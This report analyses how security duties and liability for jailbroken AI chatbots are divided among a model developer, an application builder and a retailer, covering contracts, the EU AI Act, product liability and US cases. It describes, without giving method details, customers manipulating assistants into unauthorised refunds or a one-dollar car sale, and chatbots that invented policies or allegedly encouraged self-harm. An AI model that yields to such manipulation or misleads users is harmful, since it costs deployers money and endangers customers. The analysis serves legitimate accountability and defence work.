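The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has thirteen principles and divides the parties into developers, system operators, data custodians, end users, and people affected by a system they may never have used. ETSI adopted a European standard based on the code in December 2025, keeping the roles and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standard. ETSI also notes how the roles relate to those in EU law, where a system operator can become a provider by changing the system.

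The roles fit Larkfield's case less neatly than they first appear to:

| Company | Role | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orrin Labs | Developer | It created the model |
| Tessel | Developer and system operator | It created the application, and deploys it for others under contract |
| Larkfield | System operator and data custodian | It deploys the assistant and controls the order records |

The code requires system operators to test a system before deployment, with support from developers. Tessel is both an operator and a developer, Larkfield is an operator, and Orrin Labs is a developer. If nobody tested the refund conditions, Tessel and Larkfield could each have assumed the code meant the other.

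The code also distinguishes requirements, marked by "shall", from recommendations, marked by "should". Developers must test what they release, tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and provide security updates where possible. Operators must log what the system and its users do. But the code only recommends that developers share their test results, make their documentation available, and help operators evaluate model changes, for example by letting them try a new version early. Those are the things Larkfield and Tessel most need from Orrin Labs. A deployer that wants them has to write them into a contract as requirements.

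Operators have to tell end users about unresolved threats and should describe the risks in detail. Following this provision to the letter would be unwise for a jailbreak, because a detailed description would amount to instructions. Larkfield can meet the provision's purpose by telling customers what might go wrong for them, for example that the assistant may state the wrong return period, and that the terms on the website apply.

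Developers should verify that the system includes the controls specified by the data custodian. Larkfield is the custodian of the order records, so it can specify that the look-up tool opens only the signed-in customer's orders and ask Tessel to prove that it does. This check helps only if Larkfield writes the specification.

### Where the comparison with the cloud fails

A company that leaves customer files open to the public on a cloud provider's servers is at fault for the exposure, while the provider is at fault if a disk fails. Responsibility for cloud incidents is often divided this way because each side's part works separately and each side can check whether it did its job.

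All three companies contributed to the refund in Approach 41. Orrin Labs' training left the model open to persuasion, Tessel's application logic let the model judge the photograph on its own, and Larkfield had given the assistant permission to pay without an employee's involvement. A change to any of the three would have prevented the refund, so each company can truthfully say the others could have stopped it. Scholars of accountability call this the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one person to account for a harm that several people contributed to.

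PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* compares how many control areas providers and customers share under two models. Microsoft's standard cloud model has 28 control areas, six of them shared, while one proposed model for AI has nearly 100, about 30 of them shared. The two models divide the work differently, so the counts are rough evidence at best, and PointGuard AI sells a product for the gap it describes. Its examples are more persuasive than its numbers. A single prompt injection incident, for instance, can involve the model's design, the application's logic and the checks on input.

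The parts also affect each other. If Orrin Labs releases a new version of its model, the same system prompt may work less well, and Tessel's layer can fail even though Tessel changed nothing. Orrin Labs can't promise that its model will refuse, only that it refused in some share of tests, whereas a cloud provider can promise that it encrypts stored files and an auditor can confirm it.

Companies can still use CoSAI's question about which controls failed to work out who should repair what. The answer doesn't establish how much each company contributed, which they would need to know to split a loss. CoSAI leaves consequences and remedies to contracts, regulation and company policy.

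PointGuard AI mentions "shared fate", an idea from cloud computing that carries over better than the dividing line between provider and customer. Google Cloud introduced it in 2021. Under shared fate, a provider also helps its customers stay secure, partly through safer default settings. Orrin Labs could do the same by supplying a sample tool that takes the customer's identity from the login. A builder would then have to go out of its way to create a look-up tool like Tessel's first one.

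### The developer's case and the deployer's case

A developer sells the same model to shops, hospitals and schools. It doesn't know that Larkfield accepts returns for 30 days, and it doesn't decide whether the assistant may pay out 200 euros or 2,000. Whoever grants a permission can easily limit it in code, while the developer could limit it only by making the model more cautious with everyone. Developers could ask to approve each application first, as OpenAI did until October 2022, but few small suppliers would welcome that. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms of 30 September 2026 require people who deploy its autonomous agents to set appropriate limits, monitor the agents, and take responsibility for the agents' transactions.

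The deployer can reply that it is being asked to manage a model it can neither repair nor properly inspect. Larkfield can see the model's outputs but not what caused them. Orrin Labs receives jailbreak reports from all its customers, may keep them confidential, can change the model on its own schedule, and writes the terms. Even after months of testing, a deployer can know less about the model's weaknesses than the developer learns in a week from other customers' traffic.

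Which argument is better depends on the harm. Where code can limit the damage, as with refunds and order records, the developer is right, and a deployer who gave the model too much power should not blame the training. But permissions in Larkfield's system don't affect whether the model can write malware. The harm there is the text itself, which only Orrin Labs trains the model to withhold.

Orrin Labs and Larkfield share responsibility for false promises. Orrin Labs can't know Larkfield's return period, but it can train the model to stick to what the system prompt contains and measure how often the model does so. Larkfield can reasonably require Orrin Labs to publish that figure, but can't reasonably hold it responsible for every wrong answer about returns.

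The complaint that developers avoid their share of responsibility has some support. A Security Boulevard article reports that over six to eight months, researchers at its author's company found flaws in several AI tools that let outsiders steal data or corrupt an assistant's memory. According to the article, vendors "almost universally" told them it was not their problem and put prompt injection out of scope. The article names no vendors and gives no count, so readers can't check this. PointGuard AI reports two named cases from the trade press. Salesforce disputed findings about its product, calling them a matter of configuration, and stressed human oversight. Anthropic initially responded to flaws in MCP, its protocol for connecting models to tools and data, by saying that secure implementation was up to the developers using it.

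OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now accept more than this suggests, since all three take reports of at least some jailbreaks or prompt attacks. But their programmes cover weaknesses in their own models and products. Approach 41 would probably fall outside all of them, and Tessel would have to repair it anyway.

### What the contracts have to settle

Tessel has accepted Orrin Labs' standard terms. Larkfield has a contract with Tessel but none with Orrin Labs, so any promise it needs from the developer has to come through Tessel. Tessel can pass on the promises Orrin Labs has made to it, or promise more and take responsibility for the extra itself. The real terms of OpenAI and Anthropic show how little Orrin Labs may have promised.

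**Permission to test.** Larkfield's contract should let outside testers attack the assistant, make Tessel responsible for obtaining any consent Orrin Labs requires, and require that the findings go to Larkfield. The consent should be broad. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbade customers to "reverse engineer" its services, and a tester who sends thousands of similar requests to find out exactly which ones a classifier blocks might come close to doing that.

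**Notice of model changes.** The June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement promises notice if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to choose to terminate, with 30 days' written notice. A model that becomes easier to talk into refunds has lost no functionality in any ordinary sense, so this clause might never apply to the change Larkfield worries about. The notice also goes to the account's email address, which is Tessel's. Larkfield's own contract could read:

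> Tessel will give Larkfield 14 days' notice and a test version before changing the model, the system prompt or a tool. If Orrin Labs changes the model with less notice, Tessel will tell Larkfield within one working day. Larkfield may keep automatic refunds switched off until the changed version passes the agreed tests.

The last sentence matters most, because it works even when Orrin Labs gives no notice at all.

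Nobody can honestly promise a date by which a model will resist a certain jailbreak, since retraining may not work. The British code calls for updates "where possible" and sets no deadline. A contract can set deadlines for what Tessel controls: one hour to switch off a tool, two working days to explain how it will respond to a serious finding, and 14 days to deliver a code change. If Tessel misses the 14-day deadline, Larkfield could stop paying for the function until it works.

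Tessel keeps the logs and would have little reason to hand them over quickly in a dispute, so the contract should state what they contain, how quickly Larkfield gets them and what happens to them when the contract ends. CoSAI's list for agents is a good starting point for the contents. It includes every tool call with its details, every human override and every attempt to cross a boundary. CoSAI also warns that an agent's tool-call history may count as a record under data rules, so Larkfield has to decide how long Tessel keeps it.

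**Liability caps.** Suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees from some period, often a year. If Larkfield pays Tessel 500 euros a month, a one-year cap is 6,000 euros, or 15% of the 40,000 euros that 200 customers could take between them. Tessel could be worse off. If 40 shops use the same assistant on the same terms and each loses 40,000 euros, Tessel could owe 240,000 euros even with the caps. Its API fees to Orrin Labs might come to 48,000 euros a year, and a similar cap in Orrin Labs' terms would limit Tessel's claim to that amount.

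Raising Tessel's cap would help Larkfield only if Tessel could pay the higher amount. The daily ceiling on refunds helps more. If ordinary refunds come to about 540 euros a day and the ceiling is twice that, fraud can take roughly 540 euros a day, or 3,780 euros in the week it might take to notice it, which is less than Tessel's cap.

ConductAtlas records that OpenAI accepts no liability for trial versions under its business terms, in a clause that ends "USE AT YOUR OWN RISK". The British code recommends such previews so that operators can evaluate a change before it takes effect. Tessel should use them only for that purpose and keep them away from paying customers.

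**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when a third party makes a claim against them. OpenAI's *Service Terms* include one for API customers, covering claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. It does not apply if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features or restrictions. A deployer that switches off a filter because it annoys users may therefore lose the protection, and should record who decided to do it.

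The mention of end users is more troubling for deployers. Suppose a shopper jailbreaks the assistant into reproducing the full text of a song, and the publisher makes a claim against Larkfield or Tessel. The shopper has arguably ignored a safety restriction, so the indemnity could lapse because of someone neither company controls. The clause doesn't specify whether a successful jailbreak counts as ignoring a restriction, and Tessel should ask before a claim arises. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's protection doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with other content, which many applications do routinely.

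Customers can also have to indemnify developers. Under the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces from Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer covers Anthropic against third-party claims over inputs, or over use by the customer or its users that breaks the usage policy. The same terms make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Anthropic's usage policy doesn't specify when an end user's misconduct counts against the account holder, but these clauses come close to making it always count.

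If Orrin Labs used the same wording, and a shopper extracted malware that harmed somebody, Tessel could have to pay for a failure of Orrin Labs' safeguards. Tessel would want to pass that cost to Larkfield. Larkfield should agree to this only for conduct it could have stopped, for example if Tessel had warned it about an account and it did nothing. These clauses are the best evidence for the deployers' complaint, because they shift the cost towards companies that can't retrain the model.

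### One accountable party for each requirement

The accountable party answers for the result, even if others do most of the work. In the contract between Larkfield and Tessel, the division could look like this:

| Requirement or finding | Larkfield | Tessel | Orrin Labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant never invents return terms | Accountable: sets the terms and can stop a release | Writes the system prompt and runs the tests | Publishes how reliably the model follows instructions |
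| It requests a damage refund only if the photograph shows damage | Accountable: sets the threshold and accepts what remains | Builds the photograph check | Gives notice of new versions |
| The refund tool stays within its limits | Sets the amounts | Accountable: codes and tests them | No part |
| The look-up tool opens only the customer's own orders | Specifies the rule and supplies test accounts | Accountable: enforces it in code | No part |
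| The logs are complete | Decides how long to keep them | Accountable: records every tool call | Keeps its own API logs |
| The model refuses to write malware | Reports any failure | Blocks replies that contain code | Accountable: trains the model and runs classifiers |
| The refund finding (approach 41) | Accountable: decides on the repair and accepts the remaining loss | Delivers the repair and can't close the finding | No part |

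Orrin Labs has not signed this contract, so its column records only what Tessel expects from it. Tessel should mark which of those entries Orrin Labs is committed to under its own terms. If those terms do not require Orrin Labs to give notice of new versions, Tessel has to run the tests on a schedule instead.

Larkfield can't change the model, but it is accountable for the decision to let the model pay refunds, which only Larkfield can make. Tessel would have an interest in keeping the refund function running, and Orrin Labs doesn't know it exists.

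The table also sets out who pays for most losses within the chain. If two simultaneous requests get 300 euros out of the refund tool, Tessel repays the extra 100 euros, because the tool broke a requirement that Tessel is responsible for. If a patient customer persuades the assistant to refund 45 euros, which is within the limits, Larkfield bears the loss, because Claes has already signed off on it. Neither arrangement binds customers, whose claims depend on the law.

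## Legal duties and liability when safeguards are bypassed

In the European Union, two laws cover most of what the contracts between Larkfield, Tessel and Orrin Labs leave out. The AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone comes to harm, and the revised Product Liability Directive entitles injured people to compensation. The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so state legislatures and courts handle these questions.

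### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act divides companies mainly into providers and deployers. Under Article 3, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Orrin Labs is therefore the provider of its model, Tessel the provider of the assistant, and Larkfield a deployer. A shopper who jailbreaks the assistant at home does not have a deployer's duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

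A company can be a provider without writing any code if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. Larkfield would have been a provider if it had commissioned its own assistant from Tessel and launched it as the Larkfield Assistant.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A shop's refund assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require it to withstand jailbreaks, but it does have to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* explains that providers have to build this notice into their systems, so Tessel is responsible for it.

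Larkfield would take on much heavier duties if it changed what the assistant is for. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists three ways in which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system: putting its name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Larkfield would become a provider in the third way if it used the shop assistant to rank applicants for warehouse jobs.

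Tessel would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help Larkfield comply. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help explicitly includes documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A jailbreak that Tessel knows about seems to fit that description. However, Tessel can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system, and most suppliers will probably do so.

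datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid that classification if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses. Since classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, a shop's AI assistant would probably not become high-risk just because a customer talked it into assessing a job application.

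According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked an amending law, the AI Omnibus, to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect in August 2026. The table combines the new dates from Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* with those for model developers from the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duties | Who has them | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
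| Documenting a general-purpose model and informing those who build on it (Article 53) | Model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Testing and securing models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable models | The same dates |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Providers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (Articles 15, 25 and 26) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
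| High-risk safety components in regulated products (the same articles) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

### What high-risk systems must withstand

Suppose Larkfield buys an LLM-based recruitment tool that ranks applicants, and an applicant manipulates it into ranking him first. *Article 15*, in the Commission's edition of April 2026, covers this fairly clearly. It requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance.

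The case is less clear if a recruiter at Larkfield manipulates the tool into ranking applicants by age, which its safeguards forbid. She works for the deployer and is allowed to use the tool, so "unauthorised third party" is a strained description of her. A different paragraph may apply, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults that arise from interaction with people. The article also lists kinds of attack that the defences should address where appropriate. The list does not include jailbreaks or prompt injection by name, and the nearest entry is inputs designed to make the model err.

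Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but also gives no figure, though it calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Providers have to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but not how often attacks on it succeed. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in this article and in the equivalent rules for general-purpose models. Until standards supply figures, a provider needs its own thresholds and a reason for each.

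As deployer of the recruitment tool, Larkfield would have duties under *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition of May 2026:

- Use the tool according to its instructions, and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.
- Monitor how it works, and keep the logs under Larkfield's control for at least six months.
- Tell workers about the tool before using it at the workplace, and tell applicants that it helps to decide about them.
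- If using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.
- After a serious incident, immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

The fourth duty could apply to a jailbreak that did not involve Larkfield's staff. If applicants can easily manipulate the tool even when Larkfield follows the instructions exactly, Larkfield may have to stop using it before the supplier has fixed it.

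Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and tools, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The maker of the recruitment tool would therefore have a legal basis for demanding this information and access from Orrin Labs, while Tessel has to negotiate for them.

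### What model developers must disclose and test

*Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies building on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum information, including the model's intended tasks, how it interacts with outside software, its licence, and "the acceptable use policies applicable", so a builder is entitled to know the rules its users could break.

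The annex doesn't mention test results, known jailbreaks or attack success rates. Evaluation results go in separate documents that the developer gives to regulators on request. Tessel could argue that a known weakness to jailbreaks is a limitation it needs to understand, and Orrin Labs could reply that the details are a trade secret, which the article protects. Larkfield receives nothing directly, because the developer owes this duty to companies that integrate the model into a system. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

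The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Commission presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training, and can designate others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the additional duties, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This comes closest to a legal duty to test for jailbreaks, but it is limited to dangers on the scale of the whole EU market, which might include malware but would not include 45-euro refunds.

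According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance also requires them to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about it. Larkfield separated responsibilities in a similar way when it did not let Hauser, who runs the refund function, accept that function's remaining risk. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

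A company that modifies a model may take over some of the developer's duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible after a modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which address the question provisionally, the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

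For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the amount at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Tessel's system prompt and tools involve no training, so they don't count towards the threshold. Retraining an open-weight model until it stops refusing takes far less computing power than the original training, so in practice it falls below the threshold. The test measures the size of a change, but a small change can remove every safeguard. Someone who removes them could still become the provider of a high-risk system, or be liable to people the model injures.

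### How the Product Liability Directive treats misuse

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products and explicitly counts software as a product. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction set that date because the original wording would have left out products placed on the market on 9 December. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to implement the directive in national law. A directive imposes no duties on private companies by itself, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to use existing national law in the meantime.

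Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. None of the findings so far fits these categories easily. An undeserved refund costs Larkfield money, and a false promise of a 60-day return period costs a customer money, but neither loss is a listed type of damage. Disclosing an address falls mainly under data protection law. The directive does not affect that law or claims under national contract law.

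The directive could cover an injury caused by the assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, against Larkfield's rules, that a lamp is safe next to a shower, and she gets an electric shock. She would first have to show that the fault lies in the software. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude mere information from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information, like a sentence in an e-book, or part of how the software works. The second description seems more accurate, since the software composes the answer for one customer on the spot.

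The next question is whether the assistant was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the adopted article omits "and misuse". A recital still includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. These examples are close to a teenager who keeps asking after a refusal but much further from an adult who spends an evening defeating a filter, so a company could argue that deliberate jailbreaks fall outside foreseeable use.

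Weak cybersecurity counts more clearly against the manufacturer. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and they presume a defect if the product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act could be such a requirement for high-risk systems. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but this exemption does not apply if the defect results from a lack of safety updates that the manufacturer could have supplied. Orrin Labs and Tessel therefore have a strong reason to fix known jailbreaks.

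If the court finds a defect, compensation depends on who else contributed to the damage:

| What happened | Who else contributed | Effect on compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer asked once and got the wrong answer | Nobody | Full |
| The customer manipulated the assistant into giving that answer | The injured person | A court may reduce or refuse it |
| A stranger planted text that changed the answer | A third party | Full |
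| A customer obtained malware that wiped a stranger's family photos | A third party, as the customer is not the one harmed | Full |

Under the directive, a company can argue that a user's jailbreak reduces the compensation it owes that user, but not the compensation it owes anyone else.

Tessel is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, and Larkfield could be too if it presents the assistant as its own product. Orrin Labs may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from Tessel's design or instructions. The injured customer can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. The liability caps in their contracts can affect that division, but no contract term can limit what she receives.

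Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. Larkfield's transcripts, test results and repair dates could therefore reach the claimant's lawyer. The manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may work for a new kind of attack, but it is unlikely to work for one in the tester's report.

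### Chatbot laws in US states

US states have begun to require safeguards, mainly for companion chatbots. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring, 2026) reports that Washington's governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026. The law sets transparency and safety requirements, covers manipulative techniques such as imitating a romantic relationship with a minor, and lets individuals sue over violations. California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah have similar measures.

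California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the protocol, and refer users at risk to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. The law requires no particular test result and does not specify how well the protocol must withstand a determined user. California's SB 53 requires the largest model developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

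SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, and New York's law on AI companions has a comparable exemption, so an American version of Larkfield's assistant would probably be exempt. Retailers have another reason to keep their assistants on the subject of orders, because an assistant that customers can easily turn into a confidant is harder to describe as used "only" for customer service.

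Loring advises companies to match their precautions to the foreseeable risk, since the potential harm from a shopping assistant "differs wildly" from that of an AI therapist. He also warns them not to assume that a supplier has assessed the risks of their particular use. A company whose chatbot misleads people can breach the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, even if it is exempt from the companion laws.

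Two US states restrict the argument that the AI acted on its own. Under Utah's AI law of 2024, a company accused of breaking consumer protection rules can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including foreseeability and the fault of others, so a company can argue that a user's jailbreak caused the harm.

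### Two chatbots that promised too much

Air Canada made the autonomy argument before either law existed. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

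In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind courts in Canada or elsewhere.

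Moffatt asked the chatbot a sincere question, without manipulating it, and relied on the answer. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. For Larkfield, the closest equivalent is an honest customer who is told of a 60-day return period and sends a parcel back on day 45.

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealership, talked its chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and describing the offer as legally binding. The dealership had bought the chatbot from a supplier, Fullpath, which built it on OpenAI's technology. The exchange spread widely online and the dealership took the chatbot down. Nobody got a car at that price, and no lawsuit appears to have followed, so no court has ruled on the offer.

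If the buyer had sued, he would probably have lost. The doctrine of apparent authority could bind a business to its chatbot's promises, but it protects only people who reasonably believe those promises are genuine. The buyer's own transcript would have been the best evidence that he did not, since it showed him manipulating the chatbot into offering a car worth tens of thousands of dollars for one dollar.

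Harder cases fall between these two. A customer might press the assistant for a 20% discount, get it after several refusals, and believe that persistence worked, as it sometimes does with human sales staff. Larkfield could rely on its rule against manipulating the assistant only if the transcript shows that he knew the discount wasn't available. Without that evidence, Larkfield should probably honour the discount.

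### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT is a defective product, that it gave their son harmful information and encouragement over several months, and that OpenAI failed to warn of known dangers.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company's answer attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It argued that he had broken its terms by asking for advice about self-harm, and also cited its ban on bypassing protective measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

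The court had not ruled on these arguments by January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article written from the defendants' point of view, reports that a judge was to consider on 30 January whether to coordinate the case with other lawsuits over ChatGPT. No ruling on the misuse defence appears to have been published since.

An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also left the main issues open. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, without deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The parties then settled.

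The number of lawsuits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company on 14 October, along with five from private plaintiffs.

### Whether breaking the rules excuses the company

The argument for the misuse defence is that a user who accepts the rules, meets a refusal and works around it has chosen to do what the company tried to prevent. Safeguards can't stop every such attempt. If each successful bypass made the product defective, developers would be liable for whatever harm users caused this way, and they would respond by refusing many more harmless requests.

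The main difficulty for the defence is foreseeability. OpenAI bans circumventing its safeguards because it expects people to try, and it pays outsiders to report certain jailbreaks. Anthropic has written that full robustness is "probably impossible". A company in this position can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee jailbreaks. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. Asking a chatbot about self-harm doesn't seem to meet that test, because the terms expressly prohibited it, which suggests the company foresaw it.

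However, foreseeability defeats only the complete defence. The family still has to show that the design was defective or the company careless, and a jury in California can reduce damages by the user's share of the fault. That share should be small for a teenager in distress and large for an adult who obtains instructions for a weapon and injures himself.

Whether the design was defective depends on which protections the company could reasonably have added. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find is weak evidence of bad design, and one that competitors already block with known methods is much stronger evidence against the developer. FAR.AI's minimal standard makes a similar distinction, so published tests of this kind may well appear in such trials, although a test that leaves out conversations about self-harm would be of little use in *Raine*.

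A user's breach of the terms matters least when someone else is hurt. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes at length, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her former partner, who was stalking her. She is suing over harm from his conversations, so his breach of the terms is a weak defence. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated safety system flagged and deactivated his account, and an employee restored it the next day. If she proves this, the argument will be about the company's warning about this particular user rather than whether jailbreaks in general are foreseeable. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another lawsuit, over an alleged plan to kill a user's husband.

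Testing less in order to know less would be a mistake in both legal systems. Courts generally ask what a company should have foreseen as well as what it knew, and jailbreaks are common knowledge. Under the European directive, the state-of-knowledge defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company gains nothing by not testing. Test results do create a risk for a company that does not act on them, because they prove it knew about the weaknesses.

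Larkfield faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Its rule against manipulating the assistant justifies closing an account and may reduce what a manipulative customer can claim for his own injury, but it doesn't help against claims by anyone else. Claes's signed risk acceptance doesn't make this worse because it covers only Larkfield's own money. If he had accepted a risk of injury to customers, a claimant could use the form to show that the company knew about the danger and accepted it.
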